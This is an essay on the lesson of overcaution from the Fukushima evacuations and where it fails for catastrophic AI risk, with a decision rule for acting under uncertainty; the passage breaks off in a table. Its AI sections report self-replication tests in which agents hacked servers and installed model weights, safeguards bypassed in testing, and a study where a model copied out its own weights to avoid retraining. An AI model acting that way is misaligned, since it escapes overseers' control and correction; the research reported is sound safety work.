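# Where the lesson of overcautious disaster response fails for catastrophic AI risk

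## What nuclear evacuations taught about overcautious responses

A protective action is a measure to shield people from a hazard, such as an evacuation, a food ban or an order to stay indoors. Protective actions also do harm, and sometimes they kill people. The standard example is the response to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan in March 2011. Several research groups have since concluded that evacuating people harmed them more than the radiation would have. The general rule many people have drawn from this, the lesson of overcaution, is that a protective action can do more harm than the hazard, so whoever orders one must weigh the two against each other.

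The nuclear finding came from a calculation with particular inputs, and how far its lesson extends depends on those inputs. The finding is narrower than the rule drawn from it. As stated, the rule seems to cover any hazard, including those from artificial intelligence (AI), where the protective action might be to suspend a model or pause the training of its successor.

### The response in 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off the power that cooled the reactors. Three of the six reactor cores suffered severe damage, and radioactive material escaped over a prolonged period. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than ...* (Murakami, Ono and colleagues, 2015) describes two stages of government orders. On 12 March the government told everyone within 20 km of the plant, or within 10 km of a second plant, Fukushima Daini, to leave. People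 between 20 and 30 km had to shelter indoors but could leave if they wished. On 22 April the government gave people one month to leave any other place where the accident would add 20 millisieverts or more to their dose in a year.

A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for damage to the body. Before the accident, the limit for the public was 1 mSv a year. The 20 mSv figure is the bottom of the 20 to 100 mSv band that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for emergencies, and the commission derived it mainly from workplace exposure limits. Callen and McKenna argue in *Saving Lives and Preventing Injuries from Unjustified Protective Actions* that the commission set these levels without considering how the resulting protective actions would affect people. They make the same criticism of American regulators. In one US analysis, a severe accident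 would kill nobody because everyone nearby would already have left, but the analysis left out possible deaths among elderly people from the evacuation itself.

Published counts of the people who moved differ by about 50,000. The government ordered about 111,000 people out, and roughly 49,000 more left voluntarily. *Managing the risks and consequences of a large polluting accident* (Shaw, 2020) reprints an interview from the pro-nuclear group Generation Atomic that gives both figures. Their sum is the 160,000 used in the main study of the relocation. Fukushima Prefecture's report, *ふくしま復興のあゆみ* ("Steps in Fukushima's reconstruction", 2026), does not separate the two groups. It gives a peak of 164,865 evacuees in May 2012, from a series that covers the earthquake as a whole, and about 23,000 people still away from home in 2026.

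### The deaths on each side

About 50 patients died during or shortly after the evacuation, without the medical support they needed. Callen and McKenna count more than 250 deaths among the elderly in all, and attribute most of them to evacuations out to 30 km that began before the main release on 15 March.

The official count is much larger because it covers more people and more years. Japan certifies a death as disaster-related when the strain of the disaster or of life as an evacuee indirectly caused it. Fukushima Prefecture had recorded 2,351 such deaths by 1 May 2026, compared with about 1,830 people killed there directly by the earthquake and tsunami. At the end of 2025, people over 65 accounted for nine in ten of Fukushima's disaster-related deaths, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026) ("Disaster-related deaths in the Great East Japan Earthquake"). The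 same table lists 932 disaster-related deaths in Miyagi and 472 in Iwate, two prefectures that the tsunami also struck but that had no nuclear evacuation on this scale. The contrast suggests that the nuclear evacuation explains much of Fukushima's total, though it cannot explain all of it, since the tsunami alone drove some of these people from their homes.

The true number may well be higher. Local authorities look into a death only if the family applies for condolence money, according to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026), and the application requires many medical certificates. The central government has set no uniform criteria, so two towns may judge the same death differently.

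The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) knew of no documented harm to the health of Fukushima residents that was directly attributable to radiation from the accident, and it thought future effects were unlikely to be discernible (UN Information Service, 2021, summarising UNSCEAR's 2020/2021 report). Doctors had found many more thyroid cancers among children than they expected, but the committee put these down to very sensitive screening, which picked up abnormalities that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

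Hamaoka, a critic of the report at Keio University, points out that "discernible" describes what a study has the statistical power to detect, and that UNSCEAR itself said its wording did not mean an absence of risk. The committee's own dose estimates imply about 16 to 50 thyroid cancers from radiation among girls exposed in the womb or up to the age of five. People who left also received less radiation than they would have by staying, so an absence of observed illness does not by itself prove that the move was pointless. Callen and McKenna maintain that doses would have been too low to matter even with no protective action, but that is an estimate and has to be supported by a calculation.

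Heart disease and metabolic illness also rose among evacuees for reasons unrelated to radiation. Japan's Ministry of the Environment, summarising UNSCEAR, links the rise to changes in how they lived. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, a study of Minamisoma and Soma, two cities near the plant, found that the extra diabetes after the disaster shortened life expectancy for people in their forties to seventies by about thirty times as much as radiation-induced cancer did.

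### How the J-value works

A death in an ambulance in March 2011 and a cancer in 2045 are hard to add together, so most of the research uses loss of life expectancy, the average time by which a hazard shortens the lives of a group. Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, based a test called the J-value (J for judgement) on this measure. He developed it in the 2000s to help engineers decide which safety systems were worth buying.

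The calculation begins with the dose people would receive if they stayed. A risk model then estimates how many extra cancers that dose would cause and how much life expectancy would be lost, averaged over everyone in the group. Thomas's team used the linear no-threshold model, in which each extra unit of dose adds the same risk, however small the total dose. Some radiation experts think this model exaggerates the danger of low doses, so using it favours moving people.

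Next comes a ceiling on what it is reasonable to pay for the life expectancy gained. The team takes it from the life-quality index, which in its usual form multiplies life expectancy (X) by the utility of a year's income (U), utility being the satisfaction that the money brings:

Q = X × U

Moving people out of a contaminated town raises X, their life expectancy, because they avoid the radiation, and lowers U, the utility of income, because somebody has to pay for the move. The move is worth the money as long as Q does not fall, so the percentage gain in X must at least match the percentage loss in U. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live and would lose 19 days of them by staying. Leaving then raises X by about 0.13%, so the most it is reasonable to spend is the sum that would lower U by 0.13%. That sum depends on average income in the country and on how averse its people are to risk,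 which the team infers from how they balance work against leisure.

Finally, the team divides the measure's actual cost by this ceiling to get J. A measure with a J of 1 just breaks even, and one with a J above 1 costs too much for the life it saves. In preliminary results reported by The Japan Times, spending in some parts of Fukushima reached 150 times the rational sum, a J of about 150.

*J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) applied the test to Fukushima and to the 1986 accident at Chernobyl. The Chernobyl authorities moved about 115,000 people in 1986 and 220,000 more from 1990. The paper found no case for the later move, and a case for moving only 26 to 62% of the 1986 group, or 9 to 22% of all 335,000 people.

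That range comes from two rules for deciding whom to relocate, which Thomas describes in the University of Bristol's *Evacuating a nuclear disaster area is (usually) a waste of time*. Given incomes in the region, relocation made sense for the 31,000 people who stood to lose at least nine months of life expectancy by staying. If the authorities had instead moved every settlement where one inhabitant in twenty stood to lose that much, they would have relocated 72,500 people.

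The study found no support for the long-term relocation of any of the 160,000 people at Fukushima. Had everyone stayed, they would have lost an average of 19 days of life expectancy. In Tomioka, the worst-affected town, the average loss would have been a little under three months, a figure that Thomas's article for the University of Bristol wrongly presents as the average for the whole population. Londoners lose about four and a half months to air pollution, which nobody treats as a reason to evacuate the city.

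Thomas also makes a bolder claim, that the evacuation took away more years of life than it saved. This claim does not come from the J-value, which compares life gained with money spent. His argument, in the interview that Shaw reprints, is that 1,121 deaths from physical and mental exhaustion in the first three years amount to an average loss of 37 days per evacuee, about twice the 19 days they would have lost to radiation. For 160,000 evacuees, an average of 37 days implies more than 14 years lost per death, which seems high when most of the dead were old and many were frail. At about seven and a half years per death, the two averages would be equal. The claim may still be right, especially as the official count of deaths has kept rising, but it is much less secure than the finding that the relocation was poor value for money.

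### Leaving in a hurry and staying away for years

Waddington and colleagues define relocation as a long-term or permanent move, and their verdict applies only to such moves, not to the order of 12 March 2011 to leave the 20 km zone. Thomas told The Japan Times that a temporary evacuation could be a good idea while the authorities work out the risk. Popular accounts tend to drop this distinction and report that nobody should have left. But the 50 patients died in the urgent phase, so the most vivid evidence for the lesson of overcaution concerns a different decision from the best-known calculation behind it.

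Evidence on the urgent phase comes from Minamisoma, where Murakami and colleagues studied 191 residents and 184 staff of three nursing homes. The homes were 20 to 30 km from the plant, outside the compulsory evacuation zone, but all three evacuated within two weeks because people feared the radiation and the state of the reactors, and because drugs and other supplies were running out. The comparison group was two homes in nearby Soma that did not evacuate.

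In the 90 days after the disaster, survival among the evacuated residents fell about eight times as fast as before it. In Soma it fell about two and a half times as fast as before, which gives a rough idea of the effect of the disaster's shock alone. Everything was then converted into days of life lost, added up over all the residents and staff.

| Case | Source of the loss | Person-days of life lost |
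|---|---|---|
| Evacuation on 22 March, as it happened | The move (residents only) | 11,000 |
| Evacuation on 22 March, as it happened | Radiation after that date | 0.1 |
| Evacuation put off to 20 June | Radiation after 22 March | 27 |
| No evacuation, 20 mSv in the first year | Radiation | 1,100 |
| No evacuation, 100 mSv in the first year | Radiation | 5,800 |

So the hurried evacuation shortened residents' lives by 11,000 person-days in total, about 58 days each, and spared the group 27 person-days. Perhaps 880 of the 11,000 were due to the shock of the disaster rather than the move, which hardly changes the comparison. Even at 100 mSv (bottom row), a dose at which the international commission says protective measures are almost always justified, staying would have taken about half as much life as the evacuation did.

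Adding up the risks to staff and residents hides a conflict between the two groups. Nearly all the radiation risk fell on the staff, who were younger and had time to develop cancer, while the residents bore the measured harm of leaving. The paper also could not estimate how much a move in June would have harmed the residents, or what three more months in an isolated town short of medicine might have done to them.

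*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) followed 715 residents of five homes in one city and found no significant link between mortality and either the length of the journey or the number of moves. Murakami and colleagues suspect that the loss of familiar carers and the lack of preparation at the destination raised mortality. If they are right, the harm came largely from how people evacuated, and a planned evacuation might have been far safer.

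### Objections and replies

On 12 March nobody knew how much radioactive material would escape, and later that month the government had a worst-case plan drawn up in secret. Critics can fairly say that judging the evacuations by the doses people turned out to face relies on hindsight. Thomas grants this and says his team does not blame the authorities. Murakami and colleagues say much the same about the nursing homes.

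The concession matters little for long-term relocation. Surveyors had measured radiation levels across the prefecture by mid-April 2011, and officials could keep revisiting the decision month after month as the data improved. Even so, about 85,000 of the 111,000 people under orders had not returned after four and a half years, according to the South West Nuclear Hub's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*. The concession matters much more for the urgent evacuation, because an order given on 12 March should be judged by what might have happened, given the probabilities at the time, and none of these studies includes that analysis.

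Luck also limited the contamination on land at Fukushima, because the wind carried much of the release out over the Pacific. Different weather could have put far more of it on towns. Chernobyl partly answers this objection, since its contamination did fall on inhabited land and the J-value still justified moving only a minority. Thomas can also cite colleagues at the University of Manchester, who analysed hundreds of possible reactor accidents and found relocation sensible in none of the expected-case scenarios. He can cite a model of an accident at an imaginary reactor in southern England as well, in which an average of about 600 people were relocated long-term. But these results are averages and expected cases, so a planner can learn little from them about the worst accident in the worst weather.

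Life expectancy also leaves out other losses. The historians and communication scholars Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson questioned the method and some of its assumptions in a letter to the journal, and the J-value team answered in *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2019). Thomas believes the reply dealt with every point. He says the team priced only the relocation and ignored the social, economic and medical disruption that came with it, so a fuller account would justify moving even fewer people.

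That is true of the losses from leaving, but staying also has uncounted losses, including years of worry about one's children, land that cannot be farmed and produce that nobody will buy. Weighing these losses against each other takes judgement, because the J-value counts only years of life and income. It also doesn't show who bears the losses. In a separate cost-benefit study, the economist Oka judged the Fukushima measures on equity as well as efficiency. He found that most of them cost more than 100 million yen per life-year saved (over a million US dollars at the 2011 exchange rate), so the J-value is not the only evidence that they were poor value for money.

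### What the calculation relied on

Despite these objections, the lesson of overcaution holds reasonably well for long-term relocation after a reactor accident, because of four facts about such accidents that are mostly assumed in the studies.

Japan would have recovered from evacuating either too many people or too few, though either mistake would have been painful. Even in Tomioka, staying would have reduced life expectancy by less than three months, and most of the country remained intact and able to take people in.

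The response could also have been smaller, and a finding of overreaction is useful in practice only when a milder response was available. Officials could have moved people out for a month and brought them back, or moved nursing home residents only once beds and carers were ready. Callen and McKenna calculate that a criterion of 100 mSv instead of 20 would have required no relocation beyond the 30 km zone. Cleaning up towns and banning contaminated food were good value by the J-value, and *J-value assessment of remediation measures following the Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi accidents*, by Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, assesses such measures separately.

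Radiation is easy to measure, and doses do not spread from person to person. Fukushima Prefecture used records of where about 467,000 people had been to estimate their external doses over the first four months, and 93.8% of the estimates were below 2 millisieverts. In Fukushima City, the radiation level in the air fell from 1.91 microsieverts an hour in April 2011 to 0.10 in April 2026. The hazard shrank while officials waited for better readings, at least after the reactors were stable.

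Researchers also knew roughly how much harm a given dose does, because they have followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades. Murakami and colleagues could estimate that 20 mSv shortens life by about nine days for a woman of 20 and a few hours for a woman of 80. Experts still disagree about very low doses, but only about whether the estimated harm, already small, should be even lower.

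Some AI failures may lack all four of these features. A system that copies itself between computers, or helps someone make a contagious pathogen, could do harm with no known limit, and the harm could spread while officials were still trying to measure it. Researchers have no past catastrophe of that kind from which to estimate how deaths rise with the size of the failure, and by the time they could make that estimate, a milder response might no longer work.

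## How to tell whether a hazard is bounded, reversible, slow and measured

The lesson of overcaution from Fukushima's contaminated towns rested on four facts: the hazard was bounded, reversible, slow and measured. Someone who has just received a report of a new hazard does not know whether it is similar, but they can ask whether each fact holds for it, and most of these questions can be at least partly answered on the first day.

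### The four questions

A hazard is bounded if something would stop the harm while most of society could still recover. Anyone who claims a hazard is bounded should be able to name what would stop it. For example, a fire stops when it runs out of fuel, and a reactor can release only as much caesium as it holds. An estimate of the likely loss doesn't establish a bound, because a hazard can have a small likely loss and still have no upper limit. The claim was wrong if harm appears outside the area or group it allowed for, or if the people who were supposed to contain the hazard have to flee from it.

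A hazard is reversible if officials can make up later for a response that proves too small. A milder response was available at Fukushima, but starting with one is safe only if it leaves the time and the means to do more. Every disaster causes some irreversible loss, since nobody can bring back the dead, so the test is whether the loss stops growing once officials act and whether the survivors can rebuild. The best evidence is that somebody has already carried out the remedy under similar conditions, and an untried recall plan is weak evidence. If someone applies the remedy and the harm continues elsewhere, officials were wrong to judge the hazard reversible.

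Whether a hazard is slow depends on how long the harm takes to double compared with how long people need to detect it, confirm it and act. A hazard that doubles every month is slow for an agency that can act in a day but fast for one that needs a year. Decision-makers who wrongly judge a hazard to be slow will notice that each count is out of date when it arrives, so that, for example, a team sent to ten sites finds forty.

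A hazard is measured if an instrument can detect exposure and past cases connect exposure with harm. Radiation has both. Other hazards may have only the instrument, and people can then mistake a long series of precise readings for knowledge of the danger. A hazard is probably poorly measured if competent estimates differ a hundredfold, or if the tests cover something easier than what people fear.

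"Unknown" is a proper answer to any of these questions, and it should not turn into "yes" just because nothing has happened yet.

### Fukushima as it looked at the time

In March 2011, nobody could have said with confidence that the Fukushima accident was bounded. In The Japan Times' *Tokyo faced evacuation scenario* (2011), Naoto Kan, then prime minister, recalled learning in the first days that 30 million people might have to leave greater Tokyo. He said he was not sure Japan could keep functioning as a state.

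Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, for a worst-case scenario, and Kondo delivered it on 25 March. The report, later obtained by the Japan Times, begins with another hydrogen explosion at reactor 1 that would force every worker to leave the plant. Nobody could then repair the cooling systems of reactors 1, 2 and 3, and the pool of used fuel at reactor 4 would collapse as the fuel rods melted through its concrete.

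Kondo used the limits from Chernobyl to divide the contaminated area into zones. People would have had to leave wherever the ground held at least 1,480 kilobecquerels of caesium-137 per square metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), which included places up to 170 km from the plant. The government would have helped anyone who chose to leave areas with at least 555 kilobecquerels. That zone reached 250 km and included central Tokyo. The government's actual zones stopped at 30 km that month, while the United States recommended at least 80 km, according to Quintana (2012).

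Kondo had assumed a steady wind and ignored the terrain when making the map. He told The Japan Times that the scenario was "total fiction", written to work out how to prevent an escalation. Kan remained more alarmed. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *Nuclear Energy Has No Future in Japan, Former PM Says* (2017), he credits the escape to the plant's operator, troops, firefighters, police and some luck.

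BMK's *Fukushima*, a paper from Austria's climate ministry, describes how around 600 cubic metres of water from the reactor well kept the fuel pool at reactor 4 cool by luck. The paper also cites a later Princeton University simulation that used the weather of March 2011 and assumed the fuel in this pool had caught fire. In that simulation, up to 29 million people would have had to leave their homes. A better model therefore also produced a catastrophe on Kondo's scale if the pool burned, but neither exercise gives a probability of that happening.

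These numbers count people whom a government would have moved. Kan's later figure of about 50 million, given at an event covered in Scientific American's *The Nuclear Odyssey of Naoto Kan, Japan's Prime Minister during Fukushima*, is the population within 250 km. The Princeton figure applies the evacuation criteria of 2011, which critics think were far too strict, so many of the people counted might have done better to stay. Even the worst case may therefore have had a tolerable limit in years of life lost, though that measure leaves out the threat to the state, which was what Kan feared.

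The answers to the other three questions were better, though none was an unqualified yes. Goshi Hosono, who advised Kan during the crisis, said that residents would have had enough time to evacuate even in the worst case. He had a motive to say so, because he was defending the decision to keep Kondo's report secret, but if he was right, officials could safely start with a small evacuation zone and widen it. The contamination would have been harder to reverse, since natural decay would have taken decades to make the land habitable. Instruments and dose models existed to measure the hazard, but the results did not reach everyone who needed them. The government at first withheld the output of its own fallout simulator. Quintana recounts that the operator and the regulator spoke of "partial damage" to the fuel until late May, when they admitted that several reactors had probably melted down.

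The ceiling became clear only after workers had regained control of the plant, but the studies that found the relocation poor value treat it as known. A decision-maker who applies the studies' conclusion to a new hazard needs evidence of a ceiling in advance.

### Sorting AI failures

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The severity of this dilemma depends a good deal on the kind of failure. Below, an agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, and a model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, without which no one can run it.

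| AI failure | Bounded? | Reversible? | Slow? | Measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty service that its operator can switch off | Usually | Mostly | Slow enough if users report faults | Largely |
| A cyberattack run by AI | Usually, unless vital services fail together | Mostly | No | In part |
| AI help with a pathogen | No, if the pathogen is contagious | No | Slow to prepare, fast after release | The help in part, the outbreak no |
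| Published weights of a dangerous model | Depends on what the model can do | The release, no | Misuse may take months | In part |
| Agents copying themselves beyond their developer's reach | Unknown | Doubtful once there are many copies | No | Only in easy tests |
| Lasting loss of human control | No | No, by definition | Unknown | No |

Faulty services are the class of hazard closest to Fukushima. Their faults are well documented. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice, and adds that no combination of current methods removes such failures entirely. Operators can withdraw a bad model, and overreacting also does some harm, since at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. But withdrawing a model does not always restore the earlier state. In a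 clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, doctors who had worked with AI for several months became about 6% worse at finding tumours without it.

AI-run cyberattacks are also possible now. Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in real operations, though much of that evidence comes from the AI companies' own analyses. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that the best models completed half of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 9% two years earlier. The models still struggled with attacks that required success at several stages. That finding now looks outdated, since OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. An attack that cripples a whole country for months is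 still conjecture.

For pathogens, the measurements cover the early steps. In one AISI study, non-experts with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. In other studies, novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted a biological weapon. This shows that the developers were uncertain, but not that anyone could build the weapon, and the practical barriers may be large. The safeguards don't rule out misuse either, because AISI found a way around them in every system it tested, although this took ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later.

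Published weights are an unusual hazard because their release is certain to be irreversible but may do no harm. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot patch their copies, and they can easily strip out its trained refusals and disable any monitoring. This hardly matters for a weak model, because an irreversible release can lead to an irreversible loss only if the model can do something terrible. AISI puts the lag between closed models and open ones at four to eight months, so a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model may be freely available within a year.

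### Agents that copy themselves

Much of the argument about this class depends on what counts as copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete, working replica of itself, weights included, on other machines without human supervision. AISI also requires that nobody explicitly prompted the model to do it.

AISI's test set, RepliBench, breaks replication down into component tasks, such as buying computing power. On 11 of these evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power and worst at installing themselves and staying in place. According to AISI, a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all still might not be able to. In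 2025, AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a test of the whole sequence. They instructed agents to break into a server and set up a working model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | What it copied | Success rate |
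|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's weights | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's weights | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's weights | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's weights | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with published weights | Its own weights | 33% |

Claude's weights stay on its developer's servers, so the agent installed a Qwen model instead of copying itself. The 81% figure is therefore not self-replication under either definition. Qwen did copy itself, but on the researchers' instructions. In one trial, a single instruction led to a chain of copies through four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

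The targets were also easy. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the instructions named the machine to attack. Outside the test, an agent would have to find poorly protected servers with enough of the right chips, which Air and colleagues consider the likely main obstacle.

There is less evidence on propensity, meaning whether an agent would try without instructions. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by December 2025. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a control group. The researchers had first trained it on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Results like this show that the behaviour can occur in a contrived setting, but they provide little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

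Researchers have measured an ability that grew quickly and works against undefended machines. It is still conjecture that agents would use it on their own initiative, get past real defences and survive the clean-up. Even so, the timing is worrying, because making one copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the tests, while the typical company needs ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 estimate that Air and colleagues use.

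Officials can't rely on developers' safety rules for warning of autonomous replication. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release, and Anthropic's 2026 policy omits it from the thresholds for one of its main tiers of safeguards.

### Severe loss and permanent loss

Lasting loss of human control is the hazard class with the least evidence. Computer Weekly's summary of the February 2026 international report says that AI systems could not yet cause this and that there was too little evidence to tell when or how they might. AISI calls the possibility hypothetical and uncertain, though many experts take it seriously. Both judgements predate the replication tests of May 2026, which strengthen the evidence for one component of such a scenario but not for the others. Better testing may not provide the missing evidence soon, because models can increasingly detect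 when they are being tested, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a terrible AI disaster need not be permanent. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and an irreversible loss of human influence over the future. A disaster may kill a great many people without causing any of these, if the survivors keep enough knowledge and organisation to rebuild. People could also lose their influence permanently while still living in comfort.

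For permanent outcomes that come about through a catastrophe, they write the probability as

P = p × (1 − Q)

where p is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance that, given the catastrophe, humanity avoids all three outcomes. With invented numbers, a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of avoiding them would give a 0.1% chance of permanent loss. Evidence that AI could cause a disaster bears on p. It does nothing for Q, which requires an account of why people could not recover, and even decades without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible. The formula also leaves out gradual loss of control with no catastrophe along the way, so Sienicki and Sienicki add that probability separately.

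They give no estimates for any of these quantities, and people dispute whether such estimates can mean anything. Their distinction is useful mainly as a check on claims, but it sets a higher bar than a decision-maker needs. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would count as recoverable in their scheme, but no later measure could make up for the loss, so the comparison with Fukushima fails even for disasters well short of extinction.

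### An invented example

Suppose an official receives a report that agents running on a widely used AI model may be copying themselves to outside servers. The official can suspend the model for 14 days, at a cost of $5 billion. The suspension would halve the loss if the report is true and would otherwise prevent nothing.

In version A, the loss without a suspension would be $50 billion, because the copies steal data and damage systems that companies spend months cleaning up. In version B, the loss would be $10 trillion, because the copies keep spreading and bring down services that whole economies depend on. All these figures are invented, and version B goes far beyond anything researchers have measured.

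The suspension only halves the loss because it stops only those agents that still send their requests to the developer's servers. An agent that has copied a set of weights or installed a published model keeps running.

The question about speed has the clearest answer for this report, since copying could happen faster than an investigation. Whether the hazard is reversible depends on how many copies already run on weights of their own, which the official doesn't know. The hazard is hard to measure because its signs would be large file transfers and unusual use of AI chips, both of which are routine in the industry. Versions A and B differ in the most harm the hazard could do, but the official would see the same signs in both on the first day.

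## Comparing the cost of acting needlessly with the cost of failing to act

The official who has the report of self-copying agents could waste $5 billion by suspending the model when the report is false, or allow damage that a suspension would have prevented by leaving the model running when the report is true. Nobody knows on the first day whether the report is true, but the official can work out how likely it must be for suspension to be the better choice.

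### The threshold probability

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if the hazard is real and nobody acts, and e the share of that loss that acting prevents.

| | Hazard real | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C + (1 − e) × L | C |
| Do not act | L | 0 |

If the hazard is real with probability p, acting costs C + p × (1 − e) × L on average, and not acting costs p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper when

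p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the threshold probability, above which the action is worth its cost:

p > C / (e × L)

The rule comes from weather forecasting. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, dates it to work by Ångström in 1922 and gives ice on a road as an example of an event it suits. In the simplest version, acting prevents the whole loss, so e drops out and the threshold is C / L. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss and is therefore worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

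In version A of the invented example, the loss is $50 billion and a suspension prevents half of it. The threshold is 5 / (0.5 × 50), or 20%. In version B the loss is $10 trillion, and the threshold is 5 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.1%.

Suppose the official gives the report a 1% chance of being true, and a suspension costs $5 billion in either version. In version A, it would save $250 million on average, so suspending would be a clear overreaction. In version B, it would save $50 billion on average. Version B is a case of asymmetric loss, in which one mistake costs far more than the other. A needless suspension wastes $5 billion, while failing to suspend when the report is true costs a net $4,995 billion, compared with $20 billion in version A.

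Since the two versions look alike on the first day, the official has to allow for both. If a true report had one chance in a hundred of being version B, the average loss would be about $150 billion and the threshold just under 7%. At one chance in ten, the threshold would be about 1%. So version B dominates the answer even when it is unlikely. (With a fat tail, where extreme losses swamp the average altogether, the calculation can break down.)

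A low threshold also means many false alarms. An official who suspends the model whenever the probability reaches 0.1% will act needlessly about 999 times in 1,000. A thousand suspensions would cost $5 trillion, the same amount the one justified suspension would save. A road authority that spreads salt on hundreds of winter nights can see the savings add up, but the official may spend billions without ever seeing a saving.

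That is uncomfortable, but it doesn't justify raising the threshold for a one-off decision. People insure their houses, even though insurance loses them money on average, because a fire would ruin them. The same caution would push the threshold in version B below 0.1%.

### The same test at Fukushima

The J-value is a version of this rule. In the notation used here, J is roughly C / (p × e × L), so a J above 1 means the probability is below the threshold.

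In Fukushima's contaminated towns, p was practically 1, because surveyors had already measured the contamination. The value of e was also high, since people who leave avoid most of the later dose. The relocation failed the test because L was small, an average of 19 days of life expectancy, and C was large. Where J reached 150, the threshold probability was far above 100%, so even certainty about the contamination could not have justified the spending.

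When the possible loss is larger, the test can justify action at a much lower probability. According to the University of Bristol, the cut-off for relocation at Chernobyl was nine months of lost life expectancy. A person with 40 years left who faces a 2% chance of being killed loses 0.8 years on average, or nearly ten months. So the method that found no case for relocating anyone at Fukushima would support spending as much per person to remove a 2% chance of death as was spent on relocation at Chernobyl. Anyone who accepts the first result has little reason in principle to reject the second, though they can still dispute the inputs.

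### What Jones calculated

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the same kind of reasoning to the chance that AI kills everyone. He writes that the question at first seemed to him too open-ended for standard economics.

His starting point is the value of a statistical life, the price that regulators put on small changes in the risk of death. In the United States it is about $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth

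1% × $10 million = $100,000

for each person, which is more than a year's US gross domestic product (GDP) per head, about $85,000. The sum can exceed a year's income because it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger would come once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones reckons, people might reasonably pay 5 to 10% of their income each year to be rid of it. That figure still has to be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending.

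Jones bases his reasoning on Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million people in the United States, a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The country in effect "spent" nearly 4% of GDP to limit the disease by giving up economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high, so he suggests that comparable spending to reduce it might be worthwhile.

Jones says that the comparison has many limitations, that the pandemic was relatively short, and that there is little sense that 4% of GDP was the right amount to spend. An earlier paper he wrote with Hall and Klenow estimated that avoiding the pandemic was worth much more, 28% of GDP, based on an early mortality estimate of 0.44%. The risks also differ, because Covid-19 was certain to kill some people when the money was spent, whereas the AI figure is a small chance that everyone dies. The value-of-life calculation treats a sure loss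 of 1% of the population and a 1% chance of losing all of it as equally bad, though many people would not.

The model turns this into a budget. A representative person has income y and divides it between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of a period of several years comes a single chance of extinction, δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

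where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the satisfaction from the rest of life, and β discounts V because it comes later. The best choice satisfies what economists call the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Spending another dollar on safety means giving up the satisfaction that dollar would otherwise bring. The benefit is the fall in the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the life at stake. The dollar is worth spending as long as the benefit is larger than the satisfaction given up.

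Jones then rearranges the condition to show the share of income, s, that should go on safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption, about 180 on American figures. These terms correspond to p, e and L, respectively, in the threshold rule. Using a value Jones considers low for each term, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, which suggests spending at least about 1.8% of GDP.

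For the full calculation he sets a baseline and a range for each input.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending on safety | 1% | 0 to 2% |
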